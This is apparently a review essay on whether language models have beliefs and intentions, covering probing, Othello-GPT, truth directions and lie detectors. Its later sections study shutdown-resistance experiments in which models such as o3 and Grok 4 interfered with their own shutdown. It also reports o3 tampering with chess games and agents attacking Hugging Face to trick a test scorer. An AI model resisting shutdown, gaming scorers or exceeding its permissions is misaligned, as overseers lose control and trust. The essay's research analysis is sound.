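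Findings about a model's internals could count for or against intentional vocabulary. Nobody needs to say that Chisholm's cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12, because a description of its keys and slips leaves nothing out. A good enough description of a network's mechanism might make "believes" equally unnecessary. Or researchers might find that they can't usefully describe the mechanism without saying what its parts are about.

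Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. Internal states should carry information about the world, help to produce behaviour, take part in familiar kinds of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from some process of selection. The paper leaves open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Showing that a state carries information does not establish that it helps to produce behaviour, and many of the disputes below are about that step.

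### Reading a network's activity with a probe

Activations are the numbers a network computes from its weights as it processes a particular text. A probe is a second, much smaller program trained to predict some fact from the activations alone. To build a probe for truth, researchers give a model many statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and record the activations at one layer of the network. They label each record by whether its statement is true, train the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest.

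A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and outputs "true" if the total is high enough. Those multipliers define a direction in the space of possible activations, so when a linear probe succeeds, researchers often say the model represents truth as a direction. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

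A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. A nonlinear probe may also have calculated something that the model never did, or the answer may have been obvious from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example of the last problem. Earlier researchers had trained probes to recover the coordinates of places in New York City from Llama-2's activations as it processed their names. The probe for the larger Llama-2 model scored 0.36, where 1 is perfect. Garg scored 0.33 by predicting the coordinates from short runs of letters in the names, which worked because the names often include boroughs and numbers. The probe is therefore poor evidence that the model has a map of the city. The evidence for a map of the world is better, since probes for world places did much better than the letters alone.

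To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it. If the output then changes as it would if the fact were different, those activations help cause the output.

### A board position in a network trained on lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so knowing who placed it doesn't tell you its current colour.

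Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", and the network learned to predict the next square as a language model learns to predict the next token. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Another version, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time, so the network wasn't just repeating memorised games.

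Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, only a little better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network, so it is unlikely that the probes worked out the board entirely by themselves.

The researchers then took 1,000 positions and adjusted the network's activations for each until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method also worked for 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

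Before Othello-GPT's activations were adjusted, we could predict its moves from the real position and the rules without ascribing anything to the network, just as anyone who knew where Balzac married could predict that a model would answer "Berdychiv". After the adjustment, the correct predictions come from the position that the activations now encode, not the real one.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed only because they used the wrong labels. A linear probe was right about 75% of the time with the labels "black", "white" and "empty", but 99.6% of the time with "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move.

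A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. Let s be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × s = 1. But a linear probe that has only m and s can't multiply them together. It can only calculate a total of the form

am + bs + c

and compare it with zero. For the two black cases, the totals are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. For the two white cases, they are a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. The probe needs both black totals to be positive and both white totals to be negative, which is impossible, because 2c would have to be positive and negative at once. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply m by s, so Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded even with the less suitable labels.

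Nanda and colleagues could then change the network's moves by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to its activations, which left 0.10 errors per position. "Mine" here means the discs of the player about to move. The network predicts both players' moves and does not take sides, so the discs that count as "mine" change every turn. On Black's turn they are the black discs, but only the description "the discs of the player about to move" matches how the network groups discs from one turn to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the general lesson that a model's variables need not be the ones we expect.

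Later checks mostly support these results. Garg found that knowing who placed each disc, and ignoring every later change of colour, is enough to label 80% of squares correctly. The linear black/white probe reaches only 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks those changes. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe closes 92% of the gap between a similar baseline and perfect accuracy. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

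The board explains only part of how Othello-GPT chooses its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, all the right moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably uses several methods. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the network also becomes less reliable, with the total probability it gives to illegal moves rising to 7.1% near the end.

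A version of Othello-GPT trained on about 112,000 championship games is a worse candidate for having beliefs about the board. Vafa and colleagues tested it in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). As Cao and colleagues describe the results, the network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same position. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Saying that it believes the pieces are in certain places can't explain why it gives two answers about the same position. Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in large language models. The models could solve logic puzzles about seating, but they gave inconsistent answers about what was still possible when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open.

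### Truth, negation and lies

Developers train language models to predict text, whether or not it is true, so a model might have no internal state that tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann have argued that a model could still develop one, because an accurate picture of the world helps predict what people will write about it. They consider whether any model has done so a largely empirical question.

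*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) questioned the early evidence that a model's beliefs can be read from its activations. It tested two methods of doing this on LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not". A probe that correctly classifies "Paris is in France" but misclassifies "Paris is not in Spain" isn't detecting truth in general.

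Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found two directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. One works for all statements, and the other reverses when a statement is negated. The following made-up numbers show how this can mislead a probe:

| Statement | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | 1 | 1 |
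| False, without "not" | −1 | −1 |
| True, with "not" | 1 | −1 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained only on statements without "not" may learn to add the numbers from the two directions. The sum is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, so the probe is always right. For statements with "not", the sum is always 0, so the probe does no better than chance. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn to use the first direction alone. Bürger and colleagues' classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting more complex lies.

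Garg's checks support the existence of a fairly general truth direction. A classifier that used only the wording of statements could tell true from false comparisons of numbers at least 97% of the time, so a probe's success on those comparisons alone is weak evidence for such a direction. But when Garg trained the same kind of classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, it did no better than chance, while probes that other researchers had trained on the model's activations were right 97% of the time.

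In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to lie and used their written reasoning to verify that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5, though this was partly because Cooney had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

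### Whether these states are beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for counting a model's internal states as beliefs in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The states should usually be true (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), occur across different subjects (uniformity) and typically help to produce the model's output (use).

Othello-GPT's board representation does very well on accuracy and use. Its coherence depends on the training, since the model trained on championship games treats the same position in different ways. Uniformity hardly applies to a network that deals with only one subject. The closest thing to a test of it is in *MetaOthello* (2026), which describes networks trained on several versions of the rules. Directions found with one version could change the board representation in another almost as well as directions found with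 that other version.

Truth directions, by contrast, carry over from one subject to another, but it is less clear that models use them. Marks and Tegmark changed activations along such a direction and altered whether a model treated a statement as true. But a model could use a truth direction when asked whether a drug is safe and ignore it when asked which drug to take, whereas we would expect a belief to affect both answers.

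Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* that a state could meet all four standards without being a belief. The model might merely accept something, treating it as good enough to act on. Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge can probably carry 60 tonnes but accepts, for a safety calculation, that it can carry only 40. She uses 40 consistently, and it affects what she builds, but when a colleague asks for her honest estimate, she says 60. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained to sort true statements from false ones can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

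This is a good objection to relying on a single probe and a single set of statements. Researchers could also keep the evidence the same, change the penalty for a mistake, and see whether the probe's reading changes. If it does, the state is more like acceptance than belief. Smolin and Wilder varied the penalties in their behavioural test of belief, and one number still predicted the strongest models' answers well. Repeating that test while recording activations would combine behavioural and internal evidence. Friedman and Duede would probably welcome this, since they want studies of behaviour in many settings to guide the search for states inside models.

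They also point out that "true" may be the wrong label for what a probe detects. The true statements in a set may also be the reasonable ones, or the ones that experts believe. The problem is the same as with the child who might be responding to water or to clear liquid. Researchers can reduce it by including statements that fit one label but not another, such as true claims that most people reject, but they have to think of each alternative label first.

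### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that a language model can look for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line, even though it produces one token at a time. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a network with simpler parts trained to give the same outputs with far fewer active components. This makes it easier to follow how each component, or feature, affects the others and the next token.

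In one well-known experiment, researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model had written a word of the second line, which then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended with "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line ending with "green". *Agentic Large Language Models* describes such results in terms of a goal state that the model represents ahead of time and uses to shape what comes in between.

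One might say that the model intended to end with "rabbit". Friedman and Duede discuss work by the philosopher Williams, who compares such features with five marks of intention. An intention functions to make the world fit its content, can concern the future, and can be abstract enough that many actions would satisfy it. It also involves commitment, so someone who has decided doesn't keep reconsidering, and it fits into wider plans.

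Williams applies these marks to the features found by circuit tracing and to function vectors. If you give a model several examples of a task, such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", some parts of the network respond similarly to all of them. Researchers average each part's responses and add the averages together to get a function vector. When they add this vector to the activations for a new word, the model tends to perform the same task, in this case giving the word's opposite.

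Williams argues that both kinds of state plausibly have the right function, can be abstract, and can concern text at least ten tokens ahead. It is more doubtful that they involve commitment. A model that has apparently settled on "hat" as its rhyme may write a line that would also suit "cat", because the rejected word still affects the line. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

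Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a second plan available. A traveller who intends to catch the nine o'clock train may choose a hotel near the bus station in case of a strike. This is fair, but the traveller still takes the train unless something goes wrong. We would need to know whether the model keeps to "hat" unless there is a reason to change, or whether it would sometimes end the line with "cat" merely because the software picks tokens partly at random. Having the model complete the same couplet many times would help settle this.

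### What a full wiring diagram leaves out

David Chalmers argued in 2025 that researchers should aim for propositional interpretability, explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of its propositional attitudes. We make sense of people mainly through these attitudes, and he expects them to be just as important for AI. He would like researchers to build a thought logger, which would keep a running record of what a system believes and wants and how probable it considers things. Friedman and Duede doubt that today's probes and circuits can provide such a record. They also think we can answer most practical questions by studying what models do in varied conversations, without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

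Dennett's thought experiment "Two Black Boxes" supports Chalmers's aim. jacktlab's blog post *Efficient parrots need "understanding"* retells it from Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps*. A wire connects two boxes. The first has two buttons, and the second has a red light and a green light. One button always turns on the red light, and the other always turns on the green. Each press sends a different string of 10,000 ones and zeros along the wire. Scientists can trace, switch by switch, how any string turns on a light, but they can't find anything that all the strings that turn on the red light have in common.

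The first box contains a large database of truths about the world. One button sends a statement that follows from the database, written in English and coded as ones and zeros. The other sends a statement that the database implies is false. The second box has its own database, which somebody else built in another language. It translates each statement, then turns on the red light if the statement is true according to its database and the green light if it is false. Dennett thinks that anyone who refuses to interpret the strings will never understand this regularity, even with a complete wiring diagram.

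He is right that the scientists are missing something, but they may not need to say that the boxes believe anything. A programmer who had read both programs could explain each red light by saying that a statement from one list also follows from the other. To explain why two separately built lists agree so well, she also has to say that the statements are about the same world and are mostly true. A false statement would turn on the red light too if both databases contained it, such as the mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Truth explains why the databases agree so widely, but she can explain the rest by saying what each database contains about as well as by saying what each box believes.

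The same reasoning applies to two language models that different companies trained on different texts. If both answer that Paris is in France, a record of each network's arithmetic explains each answer but not why the answers match. They match because the people who wrote the texts were writing about the same city and mostly got its location right. The models will also share some mistakes that people commonly make.

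According to jacktlab, a language model that predicts text so well must have learned something about what the text means. The small version of Llama 3 has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, far too many to memorise, so it must have found regularities in them. But those regularities needn't be about meaning. GPT-4 was better at decoding a message when the message was likely English, and the championship version of Othello-GPT usually chose legal moves without treating the same position consistently. We have to look at each case to find out which regularities a network has learned.

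Dennett gave a more general account in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". He held that data contain a real pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every detail. He used the example of the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is on or off and a simple rule about its neighbours decides its next state. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. You can predict the grid by calculating every cell, or you can predict that the glider will keep going until it hits something. The second method occasionally fails, but it saves much work. Dennett thought that beliefs are real in the same way as gliders.

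Othello-GPT's board is a real pattern by this standard. The network has about 25 million weights and hundreds of activations at every layer, but we can predict its top moves with very few mistakes from the state of 64 squares and the rules of the game, even after its internal board has been edited. Mechanistic research has not replaced this description. Singh and colleagues, in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), explain individual parts of the network by rules about which squares are empty, "mine" or "yours". If we referred to those parts only by number, we would lose the connection with the rules of Othello that lets us predict the effects of untried edits.

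### Whether a useful description picks out something real

Dennett sometimes says that a system is an agent by definition if we can predict enough of its behaviour from the intentional stance. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, thinks this leaves too much to the observer (*Can AI systems have free will?*, 2025). He instead treats the success of intentional explanation as evidence of agency, especially if no other explanation will do. A driving licence is evidence that you can drive, but it isn't what makes you able to drive. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain how things move.

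List also answers the objection that the system is really just following an algorithm. A person is a collection of cells, but we still explain her vote by her opinions. He asks which level of description contains the causes that make a difference. A state makes a difference to an action if the action wouldn't have happened without the state, and would still have happened if the state had been present in slightly different circumstances. Her intention to vote "yes" meets both conditions, while the exact condition of every neuron in her brain usually fails the first, because she would have raised her hand even if a few neurons had behaved differently.

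The board in Othello-GPT seems to pass this test too. When researchers change the encoded board, the network's moves change as we would expect from the rules of the game, across thousands of different positions. The precise value of one activation probably doesn't affect the moves in this way.

List's inference from a good explanation to the reality of what it describes is reasonable, but it depends on how hard people have looked for other explanations. For a long time, the best explanation of why the *Sphex* wasp visits her burrow before dragging in a cricket may have been that she wanted to make sure it was safe. That explanation looked weaker once experimenters repeatedly moved the cricket while she was inside, and she repeated the visit. A successful explanation can also be wrong about what kind of thing it describes. Engineers still rely on Newton's force of gravity, although in Einstein's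 theory gravity is not a force. They are right that something makes bridges sag, and Newton's equations describe its effects very well. Similarly, we can be confident that something in Othello-GPT functions as a board without being sure that it is a belief.

Evidence that a model has one mental state is not evidence that it has the others that usually accompany it. List defines an intentional agent as something that acts towards goals because of what it believes and desires. We need to refer to Othello-GPT's internal board to predict its moves after that board is edited, but saying that the network wants to play legally adds nothing to saying that its developers trained it to predict legal moves. Nobody has found a state in the network that they could change to make it aim at something else. The rhyming couplet is better evidence of a goal, because when researchers replaced the planned word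 "rabbit" with "green", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

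## Models that resisted shutdown: self-preservation or unclear instructions

To test most claims about what a model wants, researchers have to change the model's situation and see whether it responds as we would expect if it had the supposed desire, because they have nothing like the planned word "rabbit" to change inside the network. Two groups have used this method to test the claim that some models want to avoid shutdown.

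In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even after the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

Many people find it natural to explain such behaviour by a desire to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told a London audience in July 2025 about a chatbot that had taken steps to avoid replacement. Hinton said that some linguists would attribute this to statistical correlations, but he thought that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down".

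### Two explanations and five situations

Suppose a model's desire to survive is strong enough to make it disobey its users. Telling it that shutdown takes priority shouldn't make much difference, because it already knew the users wanted it to shut down. Telling it that they will also erase it should make it resist more.

The other explanation is that Palisade's instructions conflicted. They required the model to solve all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop it from solving them, without specifying which took priority. If this explanation is right, the model should allow the shutdown when told that doing so takes priority, or when the shutdown comes after it has finished the problems.

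Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested these predictions in July 2025, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported the results in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

| Situation | If it strongly wants to survive | If the instructions conflict | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | Resists | Often resists | 7% |
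| Told in advance to allow shutdown | Resists | Sometimes resists | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before all other instructions | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| Told this, and that a newer model will replace it | Resists more | Complies | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing | Resists | Complies | 100% |

The first figure overstates Gemini's resistance to shutdown, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around first. In the last three situations, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. No failures in 1,000 runs means the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, at least for those exact prompts.

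The last row is the most informative. To see why, let *s* be how strongly a model wants to keep running, *t* how strongly it wants to finish the problems, and *c* how strongly it wants to comply with the request to shut down. It resists if:

s + t > c

Clarifying the instructions raises *c*. If the model then complies, we learn that the new *c* is greater than *s* + *t*, but *s* could still be large. When the request came after the problems, the researchers used the original instructions, so *c* was unchanged and *t* was zero. Gemini complied every time, so *s* alone wasn't enough to make it resist an ordinary request. The experiment would have been even stronger if the researchers had also told Gemini then that a newer model would replace it, but they said this only in a version with clarified instructions.

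The clarified prompt added both a statement about priority and an explanation of how to comply, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. The explanation was needed because Gemini had sometimes misinterpreted doing nothing as the way to comply, and so failed to take the step that would have shut it down. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore a misunderstanding.

### Grok 4 and the wording of the request

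Palisade's later experiments gave more mixed results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Palisade tested thirteen models, and that three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When Palisade added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its current task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

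Unclear instructions can't easily explain the 67%, because an instruction to comply even at the expense of the task seems clear. Grok 4 also can't have been trying to comply and failing, as Gemini sometimes did, because Palisade counted a model as resisting only if it went on to answer further problems. But a powerful desire to survive doesn't explain why a more emphatic sentence removed nearly all the resistance. Perhaps Grok 4 gave unusual weight to finishing what it had started. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, so the perfect scores they reported don't show why it resisted.

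They tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their version of the experiment, and these worked less well than their own prompts. They concluded that the models were so sensitive to wording that the experiment could neither establish nor rule out a mild preference for survival.

Thorstad is cautious about the results for other reasons. Palisade studied one kind of task, in which resisting did no significant harm, and the resistance that persisted came mostly from one model. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread resistance. This gives too little weight to o3 and GPT-5, which resisted about nine times out of ten before anyone told them not to. Most people who give a model a task don't think to mention shutdown. These models are all from 2025, however, and newer ones may behave differently.

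### Which desire to ascribe

"It put the task first" is also an intentional explanation, because it attributes to the model a desire to finish the problems and a belief that shutdown would prevent this. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results therefore favour a desire to finish the task over a desire for self-preservation, but don't show that we can explain the behaviour without desires. Palisade's researchers also favour an explanation based on something like a drive to complete tasks, so the two groups disagree less than readers might think from their headlines.

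Training can explain some of this behaviour without this desire. Developers reward models for solving problems, so a model tends to keep solving them. That explains why Gemini carried on, and it might explain Grok 4 if its developers rewarded it more heavily for finishing. But developers presumably didn't reward these models for interfering with shutdowns. To predict that a model trained to solve problems would interfere, and would stop interfering once it had finished, we have to add that it treats the shutdown as an obstacle to solving them. That describes what the model aims at and what it takes the facts to be, whatever words we use.

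The remaining disagreement is about what the behaviour implies about more capable models. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, and staying in operation is the standard example. Commenting on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, a reader argued that the models had reasoned this way. On this view, emphatic instructions only outweighed the reasoning, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut that a model might find useful. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing "shutdown would stop me finishing this task" from a general tendency to stay in operation whenever possible. He thought the first was enough to explain everything they had seen. The reader answered that a model could get from the first to the second just by thinking harder.

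That last step doesn't follow. Thorstad points out that staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. We therefore can't predict what the agent will do without knowing all its goals and how much each one matters to it. Gemini seems to have had a reason to keep running and, when the instruction was clear enough, a better reason to stop. We can't tell from these experiments whether clear instructions will still get models to stop as developers train them on longer tasks.

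A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out, suggests a sharper test. It concerns agents that meet certain conditions of rational choice and care about the outcome but not how they influenced the shutdown. Such an agent will prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen while it keeps running, and will cause its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards. Suppose we tell a model that its answers will count only if it shuts down before the tenth problem. A model that wants only to complete the task should shut itself down in time, while one that also wants to survive should at least sometimes hesitate.

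### What happened to the talking apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, is repeating those researchers' mistakes. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and take the risk of scheming seriously.

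The most famous ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs. On seeing a swan for the first time, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make a new meaning. But she may just have reported the water and then the bird, which Skinner would have called two tacts. Nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded all the signing between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest sequence was sixteen signs, in no particular order, asking for an orange.

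Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and vague definitions. In one study of models that cheated at chess, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also just have been playing badly. The study had better evidence about o3, which tried to tamper with 74% of its games.

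They suggest that shutdown experiments may seem alarming mainly because of the story built around the task. Suppose we tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it sometimes recommends the first and sometimes the second, nobody would conclude that it is dangerous. Yet they regard this as formally equivalent to many findings about scheming, in which a model sometimes follows one goal in its instructions and sometimes another.

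Researchers could separate survival from the task more directly by interrupting the maths problems with a message unrelated to shutdown, such as an instruction to switch to a spelling test. If models ignored that message as often as they resisted shutdown, the threat to their existence would not help explain the resistance. A model that keeps running after we tell it to stop can still do damage, even if it ignores unrelated instructions just as often.

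Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing" where the evidence doesn't support them. One paper they discuss showed that models could tell whether a transcript came from an evaluation, but its title said that models often know when they are being evaluated. A model could classify transcripts without recognising its own situation, just as an image classifier can recognise indoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray his friends on stage tells us nothing about what he would do in real life.

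Researchers who defend the criticised studies accept much of the argument about controls, at least for claims about how often a model will misbehave. They point out that controls matter less when the aim is to find failures, because one clear example refutes the claim that a model always behaves well. They find the objection to intentional words less convincing. If a model is playing a character, they say, we can ascribe beliefs and desires to the character, and the helpful assistant is the character most users meet. Some add that we can't define deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes.

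It is fair to reply that the desire belongs to the character the model is playing, but this makes the ascription narrower. If an actor plays a gangster who wants money in every scene, we can predict what the gangster will do in the next one. But if a model's character seems to want to survive under one prompt and shuts down without complaint under a slightly different one, ascribing the desire to the character doesn't help us predict what it will do.

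Summerfield and colleagues grant that their comparison fails in one respect, since models are improving quickly and apes were not. Animal researchers have also made the opposite mistake, avoiding intentional words and underestimating animals' minds. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how scientists who feared anthropomorphism long refused to explain animal behaviour by beliefs or intentions, and were then surprised to find complex thinking in apes, crows, octopuses and even bees.

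### Lying, believing and playing a part

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Nanda and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, accepts Dennett's intentional stance but finds it hard to apply to deception. It defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they know are deceptive, so they must know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

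An animal can mislead others without thinking about what they believe. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines exactly as before when its owner is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what its owner believes. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would play differently if he thought his opponent had seen his cards.

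The paper describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, because if we know two of them, we can often work out the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, since animals need food, safety and mates, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we often know only what it did. At least three combinations fit a model that resists shutdown in the middle of a task:

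| What it believes | What it wants |
|---|---|
| The shutdown is real | To keep running |
| The shutdown is real | To finish the problems |
| The shutdown is part of a puzzle | To solve the puzzle |

Gemini may well have failed to comply because it was unclear whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a language model to classify Gemini's written reasoning in the runs where it did not comply at once. This question appeared in the reasoning in 33% of those runs. When they told Gemini in advance to allow shutdown, there were fewer failures, and the question appeared in 89% of them.

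Models also readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a part. In one test of honesty, researchers tell a model that it is a secret agent guarding classified documents and that there has been a security breach. The President then asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that it was, which the test counts as dishonest. But Gemini also described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins, and when the researchers asked who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often said someone who worked on AI safety. Gemini may have been writing a character who lies, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive anyone.

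Other prompts seem to change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it insisted that it was and was very hard to persuade otherwise. When it played the secret agent and similar characters, one request to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it drop the act. The researchers infer that Gemini came to believe it was Qwen. That belief would be reasonable, since a model has little evidence of its own name except what people tell it. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

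We can also catch people lying by watching what they do. A man who says the ice is safe but won't step on it probably doesn't believe what he says. A model that only chats takes no other actions, so if it contradicts itself, we may have no way to tell which statement it believes. The paper suggests studying models that take actions, as the models in the shutdown experiments did. But we couldn't tell from their actions whether they took the shutdown seriously.

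### What a wrong ascription costs

If we ascribe the wrong desire to a model, we may try to fix the wrong thing. Developers who think a model fears being shut down might try to train the fear out of it. If it was only trying to finish its maths problems, they would do better to clarify which instructions take priority and train it to stop when asked. Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe the danger they found as one of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm. Thorstad adds that some technical methods for keeping agents willing to shut down make them considerably less capable, so we should know how strong the resistance is before using those methods.

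*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* groups twenty-one concerns about human-like descriptions of AI into five kinds, covering people's knowledge, feelings, autonomy, moral judgements and institutions. Fluent replies can lead people to treat a model as a friend or trusted expert and act on what it tells them before anyone has established that it has the abilities they assume. Specialists can make a related mistake by saying that a model "understood" a request, which assumes what they may have set out to test. The review recommends matching each psychological description to an ability the system has demonstrated, and doesn't conclude that all such descriptions are wrong.

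Investigators of real incidents can't always repeat them with a clearer prompt, so they often rely on the reasoning the model wrote at the time. This is useful evidence, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that models' written reasoning often omits a hint that changed their answer. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, relied on such reasoning to describe the motives of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,300 transcripts included the agents' reasoning, and the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

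## Names that a model makes up, and whose intentions give them meaning

Investigators who study an agent's written reasoning to find its motives assume that the words mean what they would mean if a person had written them. This is easy to accept for words like "test" and "scorer", which the model learned from human writing, but less so for words a model can make up.

Suppose we ask a model to draw a castle out of keyboard characters, invent names for its parts and then describe it. The model draws three towers, labels the crooked one "the velm" and writes that the velm is taller than the gate. When we ask for the same castle without the velm, it leaves out the crooked tower. Nobody had written about that tower before, because it didn't exist until the model drew it. Yet "the velm" seems to refer to it, and we can check the picture to see whether the velm is taller than the gate.

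If a child did this, we would say that the word refers to the tower because she meant it to. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider whether we have to say the same about a model. They assume that models can do tasks like this one, without testing how reliably, and work out what would follow.

### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues regard language models as a cultural technology that passes on what people have already said, like the printing press or the library. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into a view they call bibliotechnism, which adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's words can have meaning only if they inherit it from words that people wrote.

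A photocopy inherits its meaning from the original. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word on a photocopy of the page. Nobody has to intend the copy to mean anything. If the page blew into a photocopier that was running by accident, the copy would still refer to Shakespeare.

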